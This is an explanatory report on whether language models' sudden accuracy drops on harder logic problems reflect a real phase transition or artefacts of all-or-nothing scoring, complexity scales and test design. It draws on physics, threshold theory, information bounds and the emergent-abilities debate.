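# Whether language models' accuracy collapse on hard logic problems is a real phase transition or a measurement artefact

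## Accuracy curves, thresholds and the question in dispute

Many language models solve short problems in deductive logic almost without error but fail on longer problems of the same kind. When researchers plot a model's accuracy against problem complexity, it falls from near 100 percent to zero, or to the level of guessing. This report uses "collapse" as a neutral word for that fall. Researchers disagree about its cause. Some see a phase transition in the model, comparable to the freezing of water. Others attribute the steepness to how answers are scored, the scale used to measure complexity, or faults in the tests. The threshold may also be a property of the problems themselves, in which case other solvers would run into it too.

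*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) describes a language model as a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word or token. A token is a word or a piece of one, and the model writes its answer one token at a time. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained further, largely by trial and reward, to write a long chain of thought before it answers.

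### A small problem and how it grows

Take three premises:

- Every member of the choir reads music.
- Anyone who reads music can follow a score.
- Ana is a member of the choir.

In *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation*, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2025) generated 1,500 problems that ask whether a statement is true, false or uncertain given a set of premises. They used a theorem prover (a program that does logic mechanically) to work out the answers. For example, a set of premises about Ana might prove in two steps that "Ana can follow a score" is true. "Ana does not read music" would be false if the premises contradict it, and "Ana owns a piano" would be uncertain if they neither prove nor disprove it.

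There are several ways to make such a problem harder, most obviously by adding steps. Qi and colleagues' easy problems take one or two steps, their medium ones three to five and their hard ones six to nine. Another way is to add premises that the solver does not need. Some of these, such as facts about a different person, are easy to discard, but others are not. Suppose Ana sings alto, and anyone who sings alto or plays the organ, but not both, reads music. No premise settles whether Ana plays the organ, so the solver cannot use this rule to show that she reads music, but it may spend some effort finding that out.

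One can also add logical operators ("not", "and", "or", "if", "every", "some"), the words that join or modify statements. Or one can add variables, which are separate statements that may each be true or false. Ten variables allow 1,024 combinations of true and false, and twenty allow more than a million.

These changes need not occur together. A nine-step chain of plain "if" rules may be easier than a three-step problem full of negations and false trails. Plotting accuracy against "complexity" therefore requires choosing one source of difficulty or combining several into a single number. *Logical Phase Transitions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the study that brought the comparison with freezing water to deduction problems, combines operators and steps.

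### Accuracy, chance and all-or-nothing scores

An accuracy curve shows one model's accuracy at each level of complexity. Zhang and colleagues sorted deduction problems into nine levels and drew such curves for 16 models. One was the version of Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). It answered 97 percent of the problems correctly at the lowest level, 62 percent at the fifth and 41 percent at the ninth.

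Forty-one percent sounds like partial success. But there are only three possible answers, so a blind guess is right a third of the time. That third is the chance level, and a simple correction removes it. If *a* is the accuracy and *g* the chance level, the chance-corrected score is

(*a* − *g*) / (1 − *g*).

Guessing now scores 0, perfect accuracy scores 1, and a model that does worse than guessing scores below 0. Gemma's three figures become 0.95, 0.42 and 0.11.

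The choice of *g* needs some care. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how models understand audiovisual art, uses one divided by the number of options. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) uses the accuracy of the best constant answer, which is a stricter standard. If 45 percent of the hardest problems in a set have the answer "uncertain", a model that always gives that answer scores 45 percent without any reasoning. With *g* set to one third, its corrected score would be 17.5 percent.

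Many of the experiments in this dispute use an all-or-nothing score, which gives credit only if the whole answer is right. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, score long outputs this way, including sums of numbers with many digits, where a single wrong digit means no credit. Guessing almost never produces a long sequence correctly, so the chance level is practically zero and accuracy falls to that level when it collapses. The true, false or uncertain format counts only the final word, so a model that gets eight steps right and the ninth wrong may get no credit, while a model that reasons badly can still reach the right answer by luck.

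### What physicists mean by a phase transition

A phase transition is described mainly by a control parameter and an order parameter. The experimenter varies the control parameter, such as temperature or magnetic field, and the order parameter is the quantity whose behaviour changes at the transition. *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (Kadanoff, 2009) explains both with the Ising model, a simplified magnet made of many small spins that each point up or down and tend to line up with their neighbours. Its order parameter is the magnetization, the average direction of the spins. In a cold enough magnet, the magnetization jumps from one direction to the other as the external field passes through zero.

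Strictly speaking, the jump happens only in an infinite magnet. Each arrangement *c* of the spins has an energy *H*(*c*), and at temperature *T* its probability is proportional to e^(−*H*(*c*)/*T*). The magnet's bulk properties follow from the sum of these terms over all arrangements,

*Z* = Σ e^(−*H*(*c*)/*T*),

and from the free energy, *F* = −*T* ln *Z*. A magnet with *N* spins has 2^*N* arrangements. That is a gigantic number for any real magnet, but it is finite. Every term is positive and varies smoothly with temperature and field, so a finite sum of them does too, and so does its logarithm. There is no room for a jump or a kink, which mathematicians call a singularity. An infinite sum can have one.

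This was not always obvious to physicists. Kadanoff says that the audience at a 1937 meeting could not agree on whether a sum like *Z* could explain a sharp transition, and the chairman put the question to a vote.

Real magnets are finite, so the jump becomes a slope. The slope gets steeper as the number of spins grows, until a casual observer would take it for a jump. A steep slope at one size is therefore weak evidence of a transition. The evidence that matters is a slope that keeps getting steeper as the system grows.

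A crossover is a smooth change that can look steep but does not sharpen as the system grows. The theory of the force that binds quarks into protons contains a well-studied example. In computer simulations of hot matter, a measure of how strongly the system responds to a small disturbance peaks near a certain temperature. *Lattice QCD* (2014) compares this peak in two cases. In a simplified version of the theory without quarks, the peak grows in proportion to the simulated volume, which indicates a true transition. With quarks at their real masses, the peak stops growing, which indicates a crossover. Physicists had to compare several volumes to tell the two cases apart, a method called finite-size scaling.

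For a language model, complexity can stand in for the control parameter and accuracy for the order parameter, but it is much less clear what should stand in for the number of spins. Candidates include the number of variables in the problem and the number of parameters in the model, and a curve that sharpens as one increases might not sharpen as the other does. Anyone who uses "phase transition" in the strict sense therefore has to specify which quantity grows.

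### Sharp thresholds and three similar curves

Mathematicians have a related idea, the sharp threshold, that suits finite problems better. *Searching for (sharp) thresholds in random structures* (Perkins, 2024) introduces it with coins. If *N* coins each land heads with probability *p*, the likelihood that at least a third of them show heads climbs from near 0 to near 1 as *p* rises past one third. With 100 coins, the likelihood rises from 10 to 90 percent as *p* goes from about 0.27 to 0.39. With 10,000 coins, the same rise happens between about 0.327 and 0.339. The width of this window shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, while its location stays near one third.

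A threshold is sharp if the width of the window, divided by the value of *p* at which the likelihood is one half, tends to zero as *N* grows. Otherwise it is coarse. For example, the event that at least one of *N* coins shows heads, each with probability *p* of heads, has a coarse threshold. As *N* grows, the window moves to smaller values of *p* and narrows in proportion, so that ratio stays the same.

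A convenient measure of an accuracy curve's steepness is its width ratio, the complexity at which the chance-corrected score is 10 percent divided by the complexity at which it is 90 percent. A vertical drop has a ratio of 1. The ratio depends on the complexity scale, since taking the square root of every complexity value turns a ratio of 4 into a ratio of 2. But that choice of scale does not affect whether the ratio tends to 1, so the trend is more informative than any single value.

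Three different accuracy curves can pass through 50 percent at a complexity of 20 steps. The first is the curve for a model whose mistakes are independent. If its error rate per step is *e*, its chance of getting all *N* steps right is (1 − *e*)^*N*. The second is a smooth crossover that follows an S-shaped logistic curve, one of several forms that Hou and colleagues fitted to their data. The third is a sharp threshold at a large system size.

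| Curve | 2 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps | 160 steps | Width ratio | Ratio as size grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 93% | 71% | 50% | 25% | 0.4% | 22 | stays at 22 |
| Smooth crossover | 99% | 92% | 50% | 0.7% | 0% | 2.6 | stays above 1 |
| Sharp threshold | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 1.1 | tends to 1 |

A researcher who tested only 2 steps and 160 steps would see much the same result in all three cases, with near-perfect success at 2 steps and none at 160. Tests at 10 and 40 steps would easily distinguish the first curve from the other two. Those two can be told apart only at larger sizes, because a sharp threshold in a small system can have exactly the same shape as the curve in the second row.

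The 22 in the first row is about ln 0.1 / ln 0.9, and it is the same for every small error rate. A model with a tenth of the errors gets ten times as far before its accuracy drops to 90 percent, and ten times as far before it drops to 10 percent. This is the same as the "at least one head" case, with a mistake in place of the head. Because the ratio stays fixed, independent mistakes can make a long answer wrong but cannot produce a sudden drop in accuracy.

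### Ability against size, accuracy against complexity

An older argument about sudden changes in language models sounds similar but concerns a different plot. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) held the task fixed and plotted performance against model scale, usually measured by training computation, so each point was a different model. On arithmetic problems, the GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of computation, then jumped well above chance at 13 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues called such abilities emergent and likened the change to a phase transition. Critics soon replied that some of the jumps disappear when performance is scored with smoother metrics.

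This report is about accuracy curves, which show how a fixed model's accuracy changes as problems get harder. Zhang and colleagues tested Gemma 3 in four sizes, so their results also show how accuracy changes with model size. At the fifth level of complexity, accuracy rises from 38 percent for the 1-billion-parameter model to 70 percent for the 27-billion-parameter model. On the 12-billion-parameter model's accuracy curve, accuracy falls from 97 to 41 percent across the nine levels.

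An explanation of why abilities seem to appear suddenly in larger models does not automatically explain why one model's accuracy should fall suddenly on harder problems. If mistakes are again independent and scoring is all-or-nothing, better models that raise per-step accuracy from 95.5 to 99.8 percent on a 50-step problem raise the share of fully correct answers from 10 to 90 percent, which looks like a leap. When a single model is given longer problems, the same formula produces the long, gentle decline in the first row of the table.

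### Forecasting failure from easier problems

The dispute matters in practice because it bears on whether tests on easy problems can predict failure on hard ones. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes understanding sudden changes in ability with model size as fundamental to reliability and safety. The same concern applies to a user who has seen a model solve ten-step problems and is about to give it a forty-step one.

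If mistakes are independent, the 93 percent accuracy at two steps implies an error rate of about 3.4 percent per step, which gives 25 percent accuracy at forty steps. The crossover is harder to forecast because the forecaster needs to know the curve's rough shape. But the model already fails on about 8 problems in 100 at ten steps, which gives some warning.

The sharp threshold comes without such a warning. If the third curve in the table is also logistic, the failure rate at ten steps is about one in 70 billion, too low to detect with a test of any feasible size. A model could then have a flawless record at ten steps and still fail completely at forty. Predicting the drop would require other evidence, perhaps from smaller systems in which the drop is still wide enough to measure, or from the mathematics of the problems. In random logical formulas, for example, solutions all but vanish above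 a certain ratio of clauses to variables.

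## The claim that deduction fails at a critical complexity

Zhang and colleagues argue that a language model reasons reliably up to some level of logical complexity, and that its accuracy then collapses to chance level within a narrow range. They suggest a model may go through more than one such range, as water goes from ice to liquid and from liquid to steam. They regard the failure as intrinsic to current models, so that neither better prompts nor further training removes it. They released the paper in January 2026 and presented it in July at ACL, a leading conference on computational linguistics.

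### One number for logical difficulty

An accuracy curve needs a complexity scale. Earlier studies mostly counted hops, the inference steps that lead from the premises to the answer. Zhang and colleagues thought this too coarse, because some operators demand more of a solver than others. "One or the other but not both", for instance, forces it to consider separate cases. Their Logical Complexity Metric, or LoCM, counts the operators in the premises, multiplies each count by a weight, adds twice the number of hops and takes the square root:

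LoCM = √( Σ *w*(*o*) *n*(*o*) + 2*h* ).

Here *n*(*o*) is the number of times operator *o* occurs, *w*(*o*) is its weight and *h* is the number of hops. The weight is 1 for "and" and "or", 2 for "not", "every" and "some", 3 for "if" and "if and only if", and 3.5 for exclusive or ("one or the other but not both").

In the earlier example of Ana and her choir, "every member of the choir reads music" becomes "for every person, if that person is in the choir, that person reads music" in logical notation. The "every" and the "if" together add 5. The rule that anyone who reads music can follow a score adds another 5, and the bare fact that Ana is in the choir adds nothing. The two hops add 4. The total is 14, so the LoCM is √14, or about 3.7.

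The false trail adds a fact and a rule. Ana sings alto, and anyone who sings alto or plays the organ, but not both, reads music. The rule contains an "every", an "if" and an exclusive or, with a total weight of 8.5. This raises the LoCM to √22.5, about 4.7, although the proof still takes two hops. A seven-step problem worked through in Zhang and colleagues' appendix has a total operator weight of 38.5 and a LoCM of about 7.25.

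Zhang and colleagues chose the weights partly by intuition and partly by testing many combinations on a held-out set of problems to find the strongest correlation between LoCM and accuracy. They chose the square root because it gave a stronger correlation (−0.399) than the untransformed sum (−0.391) or a logarithm (−0.384). A correlation of −1 would mean that accuracy falls in a straight line as LoCM rises, and 0 would mean no linear relation.

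Tuning a difficulty scale on accuracy and then using it to explain accuracy more or less guarantees a downward trend, so it looks circular, but it does not favour an abrupt drop. Correlation is highest when the points lie on a straight line, so choosing among transformations of the same sum by correlation selects the one on which accuracy falls most evenly. If an abrupt drop remains after that, the choice of transformation did not create it.

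The gain over plain hop-counting is small, though. Hops alone correlate with accuracy at −0.370 and operators alone at −0.385, so the two carry much the same information. Even the best version accounts for only about 16 percent of the variation in accuracy. Any scale would get a low figure if the correlation was calculated over single right-or-wrong answers, and Zhang and colleagues do not specify whether it was. Still, two problems with the same LoCM may differ considerably in difficulty.

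### Sixteen models and their critical intervals

The test set contains 1,500 problems and extends the theorem-prover method of Qi and colleagues. The language models GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max independently translated every statement into logical notation, and people settled cases where the translations differed.

The 16 models are nine from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, four sizes of Gemma 3, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano and Mini, and DeepSeek V3.1. All date from 2025 or earlier. The prompt asked each model for its reasoning as well as its answer, which matters for the theory below.

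Zhang and colleagues marked one or two "critical intervals" on each accuracy curve, ranges of LoCM in which accuracy drops sharply before it levels off again. The 4- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 have two, while the 1- and 27-billion-parameter versions have one. They report that accuracy approaches one third beyond the last interval and infer that the model is then essentially guessing, although the models' accuracy ranges from 33 to 50 percent at the hardest of the nine levels. They give no numerical rule for how steep a drop must be to count as critical. They say that the intervals differ between models and that anyone using them must locate them again each time.

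### Why they call the failure intrinsic

Part of the paper's case is that the pattern appears in all 16 models tested, open and closed, from four developers. A quirk in one company's training data would presumably not have affected the other companies' models. Greater size does not reliably help either. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 answered 70.2 percent of the problems correctly overall, and the 32-billion-parameter version 68.3 percent. These results are good evidence against a cause confined to a few models, but weaker evidence that the cause lies in the models at all. All 16 were given the same test, so a flaw in the test or a threshold in the problems would also affect them all.

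Problems with more premises contain more operators, so LoCM might simply measure length, and models may do worse on long texts for reasons that have little to do with logic. To control for length, Zhang and colleagues took problems with nearly the same number of premises and divided them into four ranges of LoCM.

| Number of premises | Lowest LoCM range | Second range | Third range | Highest range |
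|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 (LoCM 1.4 to 5.4) | 96.8% | 95.3% | 93.1% | 85.4% |
| 14 to 17 (LoCM 5.1 to 9.7) | 77.8% | 66.7% | 61.7% | 49.6% |

Accuracy falls in both rows, so premise count cannot be the whole explanation. Accuracy is also similar where the two rows have similar LoCM values, at 85 percent for short problems with a LoCM of about 5 and 78 percent for much longer ones with a LoCM just above that. This suggests that the metric captures something real.

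The table shows no sharp drop in accuracy. Accuracy declines by at most 12 points from one range to the next, and on the longer problems it is still around half at the top of the scale. Averaging over models whose accuracy drops at different points could hide a sharp drop, and Zhang and colleagues do not state which models these figures cover. As it stands, the control is better evidence for their metric than for the phase transition.

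Their most distinctive argument is that the remedies they tried failed. If the collapse came from poor prompting or unfamiliar material, better prompts or more practice should postpone it. They tried both on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, asking it for a chain of thought and, separately, training it in two stages. They first trained one copy of the model on English sentences and another on logical notation, and blended the two sets of parameters. Then they trained the blend on easy, medium and hard problems in turn, keeping the easier ones in the mix so that the model would not forget how to solve them.

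| Method | Low complexity | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60.6% | 49.8% | 38.6% |
| Chain of thought | 75.5% | 58.4% | 39.4% |
| Chain of thought after the training | 84.0% | 64.2% | 46.8% |

Chain of thought adds 15 points on the easy problems and less than one on the hard ones, roughly as expected if prompting cannot remove the limit. Zhang and colleagues report that both remedies raise accuracy, but it still starts to drop at the same complexity. They conclude that the transitions arise from "intrinsic properties of current model architectures and inference mechanisms".

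The training result fits that conclusion less well. Training adds 7 points on the hard problems, which more than doubles the chance-corrected score there, from 0.09 to 0.20. A raised curve is also hard to tell from a shifted one when the curve slopes downwards. If accuracy rises by ten points at every level of complexity, it also crosses 60 percent at a higher complexity. The claim that the onset did not move therefore depends on where the curve bends, and Zhang and colleagues report no measurement of that.

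The chains of thought were also short. In their analysis of answer length, the longest answers were 415 tokens, or a few hundred words. Accuracy was 95 percent for answers of up to 63 tokens and around 40 percent for those above 180. They interpret this as a sign that models write more when a problem is too hard for them, which is plausible. But a reasoning model may write many thousands of tokens, so we cannot infer from this experiment how one would perform at the same LoCM.

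### Cliffs in other tests

Researchers have also reported sudden drops on other kinds of problem. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) describes "phase-transition-like behavior" on most of its tasks, which have a finite set of states and explicit rules about which moves are valid. Models were frequently correct at the first two levels of difficulty. Partial failures were common at the next levels, where a model would state the rules correctly and then break one of them. From the fifth level on, models often produced invalid or unfinished output, even with large token budgets. The study warns against concluding that models stop reasoning at high complexity. Their reasoning becomes unreliable, which is a more gradual failure than a physical phase transition such as water freezing.

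Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) named the drop the "difficulty cliff" in *REASONING GYM*. Their library generates problems for more than 100 tasks, and they tested models on an easy and a hard version of each. From the easy version to the hard one, the accuracy of OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini fell by 71.9 percent on code and 33.8 percent on graph problems. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, fell by 61.8 and 29.6 percent.

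Two difficulty settings, like the tests at only 2 and 160 steps, cannot show the shape of a curve, however large the drop in accuracy between them. The gap between easy and hard also varies widely by task. In one task the model rotates a grid of numbers, with 2 to 10 rows in the easy version and 25 to 50 in the hard one. Logic tasks change less. Propositional problems go from 2 to 4 variables up to 4 to 8, and zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who owns what, go from four people to five. In the four-by-four sudoku, the "hard" version leaves fewer cells empty than the easy one. The difficulty cliff is a difference between two averages, and a steady decline in accuracy would produce the same difference.

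### An information limit with a bend in it

Zhang and colleagues observed a collapse without deriving it from theory. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) offers a derivation for a related task, multi-hop question answering. To answer a two-hop question such as "Where was the conductor of Ana's choir born?", the model has to find the conductor's name in one passage and the birthplace in another, among many similar passages about other choirs.

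On this account, the model's output is a channel of limited capacity. The information demand, *β*, is the uncertainty about the answer in bits. If there are 1,024 equally likely answers, *β* is 10. The capacity, *C*, is the most information the output can carry. The output cannot remove more than *C* bits of uncertainty, so at least *β* − *C* bits remain.

Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, connects the remaining uncertainty with mistakes. Suppose the accuracy is *a* and there are *M* possible answers. Someone who sees the output is unsure whether the answer is right, which amounts to *h*(*a*) bits and never more than one. If it is wrong, any of the other *M* − 1 answers could be the right one. Together these put a limit on the uncertainty that can remain, so

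*h*(*a*) + (1 − *a*) log₂(*M* − 1) ≥ *β* − *C*.

When all the answers are equally likely, *β* equals log₂ *M*. Replacing *h*(*a*) with its maximum of 1 then gives a simpler ceiling:

*a* ≤ min{1, (*C* + 1)/*β*}.

The ceiling stays at 100 percent until the demand reaches *C* + 1. There it bends, and from then on it falls in inverse proportion to the demand. Wan and colleagues call this the accuracy cliff. To connect it with real questions, they assume that the demand grows with the length of the text, *L*, and exponentially with the number of hops, *h*:

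*β* = *β*₀ + *αLγ*^(*h*−1).

The reasoning is that uncertainty left over from one hop carries into the next. If *γ* is 2, each extra hop doubles the second term, so a model with capacity to spare at two hops can be far over its limit at four.

They tested this on 7,200 invented questions of one to four hops, in texts of 500 to 10,000 tokens. They scored answers by F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with the correct answer. With chain of thought, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored 0.98 on four-hop questions in the shortest texts, 0.49 at 4,000 tokens and 0.09 at 10,000. The fitted formula's predictions differed from the actual scores by 0.03 on average.

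The fit is close, but the bound alone does not explain why the drop is steep. The ceiling is not particularly steep as a function of *β*. It is 90 percent when *β* is (*C* + 1)/0.9 and 10 percent when *β* is (*C* + 1)/0.1, so *β* must grow ninefold between the two, whatever the capacity. The ceiling becomes steep only when plotted against hops. With the fitted *γ* of about 2.1, the fall from 90 to 10 percent takes three hops. In a model with a much larger capacity, the drop would begin later but still take three hops. Relative to its location, the drop would therefore narrow as capacity grows, as a sharp threshold does. But this follows from the assumption that demand grows exponentially with hops, which Wan and colleagues chose and fitted rather than proved.

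The fitted curve is also not an upper bound. Wan and colleagues chose the parameters that best fit the data, so the curve runs through the scores rather than above them. For two hops and 10,000 tokens, the curve gives a ceiling of 0.64, but the model scored 0.76.

Taken literally, the theorem applies even less well to deduction problems. The only answers are true, false and uncertain, so *β* is at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, while a single token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry more than 16. Strictly speaking, *β* is zero, because the premises determine the correct answer. The fitted *β* and *C* are better understood as summaries of how a model performs on long, complicated texts than as quantities of information in Fano's sense.

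Wan and colleagues also disagree with Zhang and colleagues about whether chain of thought delays the drop in accuracy. In Wan and colleagues' fits, it raises the capacity from 67.5 to 131 and lowers *γ* from 3.0 to 2.1, so the drop starts later. Zhang and colleagues found that the drop starts in the same place. Both may be right, since the tasks and models differ, but the onset moves with the prompt in one task, so it isn't safe to call the limit intrinsic in general.

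### How many hops fit in a single pass

A different theoretical argument is based on the models' structure. All of them are transformers, networks with a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every token gathers information from other tokens through a weighted lookup called attention. One pass through all the layers produces one new token. A model that must answer immediately has to fit its whole chain of reasoning into that pass.

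*Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026) cites a proof that a single layer cannot combine two lookups, as in "the teacher of Ana's mother", when there are too many people. A layer with *H* attention heads (lookups that run in parallel), *d* numbers per token and *p* bits per number cannot do this for *n* people if *H*(*d* + 1)*p* is less than *n* log *n*.

An extra layer can double the number of lookups a transformer chains together. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) studies a task in which the solver starts at the last letter of a string, finds that letter's previous occurrence, moves to the letter right after it, and repeats this for *k* hops. For *k* hops, ⌊log₂ *k*⌋ + 2 layers are enough. Once every position holds a pointer one hop back, the next layer can join pairs of pointers into two-hop ones,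 and the layer after that can join those into four-hop ones. If a well-known conjecture about parallel computing is true, the number of layers also has to grow at least in proportion to log *k*.

Sanford and colleagues then trained small transformers on the task. Those with four layers did well up to 4 hops, those with five up to 8, and those with six up to 16. The theory predicts this threshold, which comes from the architecture.

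By the same formula, however, 40 layers are enough for more than 500 billion hops, so depth alone cannot explain a large model's failure at nine. The limit may be lower for other kinds of lookup. *AgentVidBench* (2026) states more generally that, for any transformer of fixed size, some composition problem with enough hops is impossible in a single pass. The proof assumes that the pattern of attention does not depend on the query, but in ordinary transformers it does. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) relies on a similar restriction and describes the unrestricted case as apparently still open. A theorem about the worst problem at some unspecified number of hops also does not predict where a given model's accuracy will drop on typical problems, or how steeply.

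In practice, models manage far fewer hops than their depth would allow. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o could not combine two newly learned, invented facts without writing out the intermediate step, though they could when one of the facts was real. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) found that most models trained from scratch scored near chance on two-hop questions. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50 percent, and placing 500 tokens of unrelated text before the question removed most of that advantage.

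Commercial models do better. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 percent of two-hop questions and 34 percent of three-hop questions correctly, while Claude Opus 4 answered 31 percent and 7 percent. These figures suggest that models learn multi-hop reasoning slowly and imperfectly, and are still well short of any hard limit of the architecture.

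When a model writes out its steps, each new token gives it another pass through its layers, and it can read its own earlier results. *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* cites a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that a sufficiently long chain of thought extends what a transformer can compute, but adds that researchers still dispute whether this removes the bottleneck. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that, with a chain of thought, a single layer can answer *k*-hop questions that would otherwise take *k* layers in its constructions. However, Sanford and colleagues show that a one-layer transformer of modest width must write at least *k* tokens to answer a *k*-hop question.

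The models in Zhang and colleagues' main experiment wrote out their reasoning, so the limits on a single pass do not directly explain those accuracy curves. A defender of the phase transition could reply that the model still produces each written step in a few passes. In a problem with 17 premises, each step requires choosing the few that help reach the answer, and this choice might exceed what a pass can do even if the inference itself is easy. If so, errors on hard problems should cluster at the steps with the most competing premises. Zhang and colleagues' accuracy figures cannot test this, because they record only whether the final answer was correct.

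## The claim that the scoring creates the collapse

An all-or-nothing score can make a gradual change look sudden. Researchers first worked this out for plots of ability against model size. Wei and colleagues had reported dozens of abilities that small models lacked and large ones had, which they defined as abilities that could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. One example is Word in Context, a test of word meaning. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the changes they had suggested.

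Wei and colleagues already had some doubts about exact match, an all-or-nothing score that can hide small improvements in a long answer. On six tasks, they found that the probability of the correct answer rose with model size before accuracy did. But they considered the scoring an incomplete explanation at best, because accuracy also jumped on classification tasks, where the answer is a single label.

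### How steady improvement turns into a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), developed this doubt into a full alternative explanation. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. Average loss falls smoothly as models grow. For illustration, Schaeffer and colleagues assume a power law in the number of parameters, *N*:

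loss = (*c*/*N*)^*a*,

where *c* and *a* are positive constants. The probability of getting a token right is then *p* = e^(−loss), which rises smoothly towards 1.

If the answer is *L* tokens long and mistakes are independent, the model gets the whole answer right with probability *p*^*L*. The average number of wrong tokens is *L*(1 − *p*). Suppose four models of increasing size work out sums with five-digit answers, one token per digit:

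| Chance of getting each digit right | All five digits right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

Each model makes one fewer mistake than the last, but all-or-nothing scoring makes the first two look equally bad and the fourth look like a sudden improvement.

Small test sets make this worse. On a test of 100 sums, the first model would most likely score exactly zero, which looks like a complete lack of the ability. Having few large models to test also makes it worse. Under the power law, the share of fully correct answers is e^(−*L*(*c*/*N*)^*a*), so *N* must grow by a factor of about 21.9^(1/*a*) for the share to rise from 10 to 90 percent, or about 480 if *a* is 0.5. The four GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could test ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, a factor of 500.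 With only four points, a rise spread over that whole range can easily look like a sudden jump.

Answer length does not appear in that factor. Longer answers move the rise to larger models, but they do not make it steeper on a logarithmic scale of model size.

### Re-scoring the same answers

Schaeffer and colleagues collected the GPT-3 models' answers to two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions. The longer answers showed the familiar jump when scored by exact match. They then scored the same answers by edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct them, and found steady improvement with model size. They also generated many more test problems and scored the answers by exact match. Even the smallest models scored above zero on this larger set, and each model's accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as *p*^*L* predicts.

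"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also analyses published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from many contributors, because most other models could not be queried. Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed possible jumps. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei compiled by hand, more than 92 percent appeared under just two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives one point if the correct option has the highest probability. It would help to know what share of all BIG-Bench results use those two metrics, since a very common metric would account for many of the jumps anyway. But many tasks are scored with several metrics, and the other metrics did not show the jumps on the same tasks.

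"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also rescored the answers of Google's LaMDA models, which was possible because BIG-Bench includes their outputs. The tasks it rescored were ones where the multiple-choice score had jumped. It used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability the model gave each option and the correct value (1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest), so lower is better. The jumps disappeared when the tasks were scored this way.

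In their last experiment, they deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, a sudden "ability" to reconstruct images appeared. They got the same effect with networks that classify handwritten characters when they gave credit only if every character in a sequence was right.

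This proves that a metric can create a jump, though not that it created every jump in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported emergent abilities were mirages, not that emergent abilities are impossible. Their paper won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine-learning conference, and people have often cited it for the stronger claim.

### Jumps that survive a smoother score

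Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They plotted performance against pre-training loss, the average loss on the training text, rather than against size. On eight of twelve test sets, performance improved smoothly from the start. On the other four, made up of exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

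For the two sets of exam questions, Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability that the model gave to the correct option. Performance on this continuous measure still started to improve at the same point. The Brier score did improve before then, which seems to support Schaeffer and colleagues. Du and colleagues reply that the score can improve without the model getting any better at identifying the right answer. On a test with four options per question, each correct a quarter of the time, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25 percent scores 0.75. Neither can tell which answer is right, so only a score below 0.75 shows knowledge. By their reckoning, only the largest LaMDA model beats the equivalent threshold on the tasks that Schaeffer and colleagues rescored.

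This is a good objection to the LaMDA result, but it does not affect the arithmetic result, where the re-scoring counted wrong digits. Du and colleagues found that performance is flat and then rises gradually. Their results support a threshold at which learning starts to show, but not a sudden jump to competence.

In a 2024 follow-up with six other researchers, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found that wrong options make multiple-choice scores harder to predict. On one science test, the log-probability of the correct answer closely tracked training computation for about 90 percent of the questions. When they compared it with the probabilities of the wrong options, as multiple-choice scoring requires, the figure fell to about 40 percent. Switching from accuracy to the Brier score did not restore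 it, which shows that a continuous score is not necessarily predictable.

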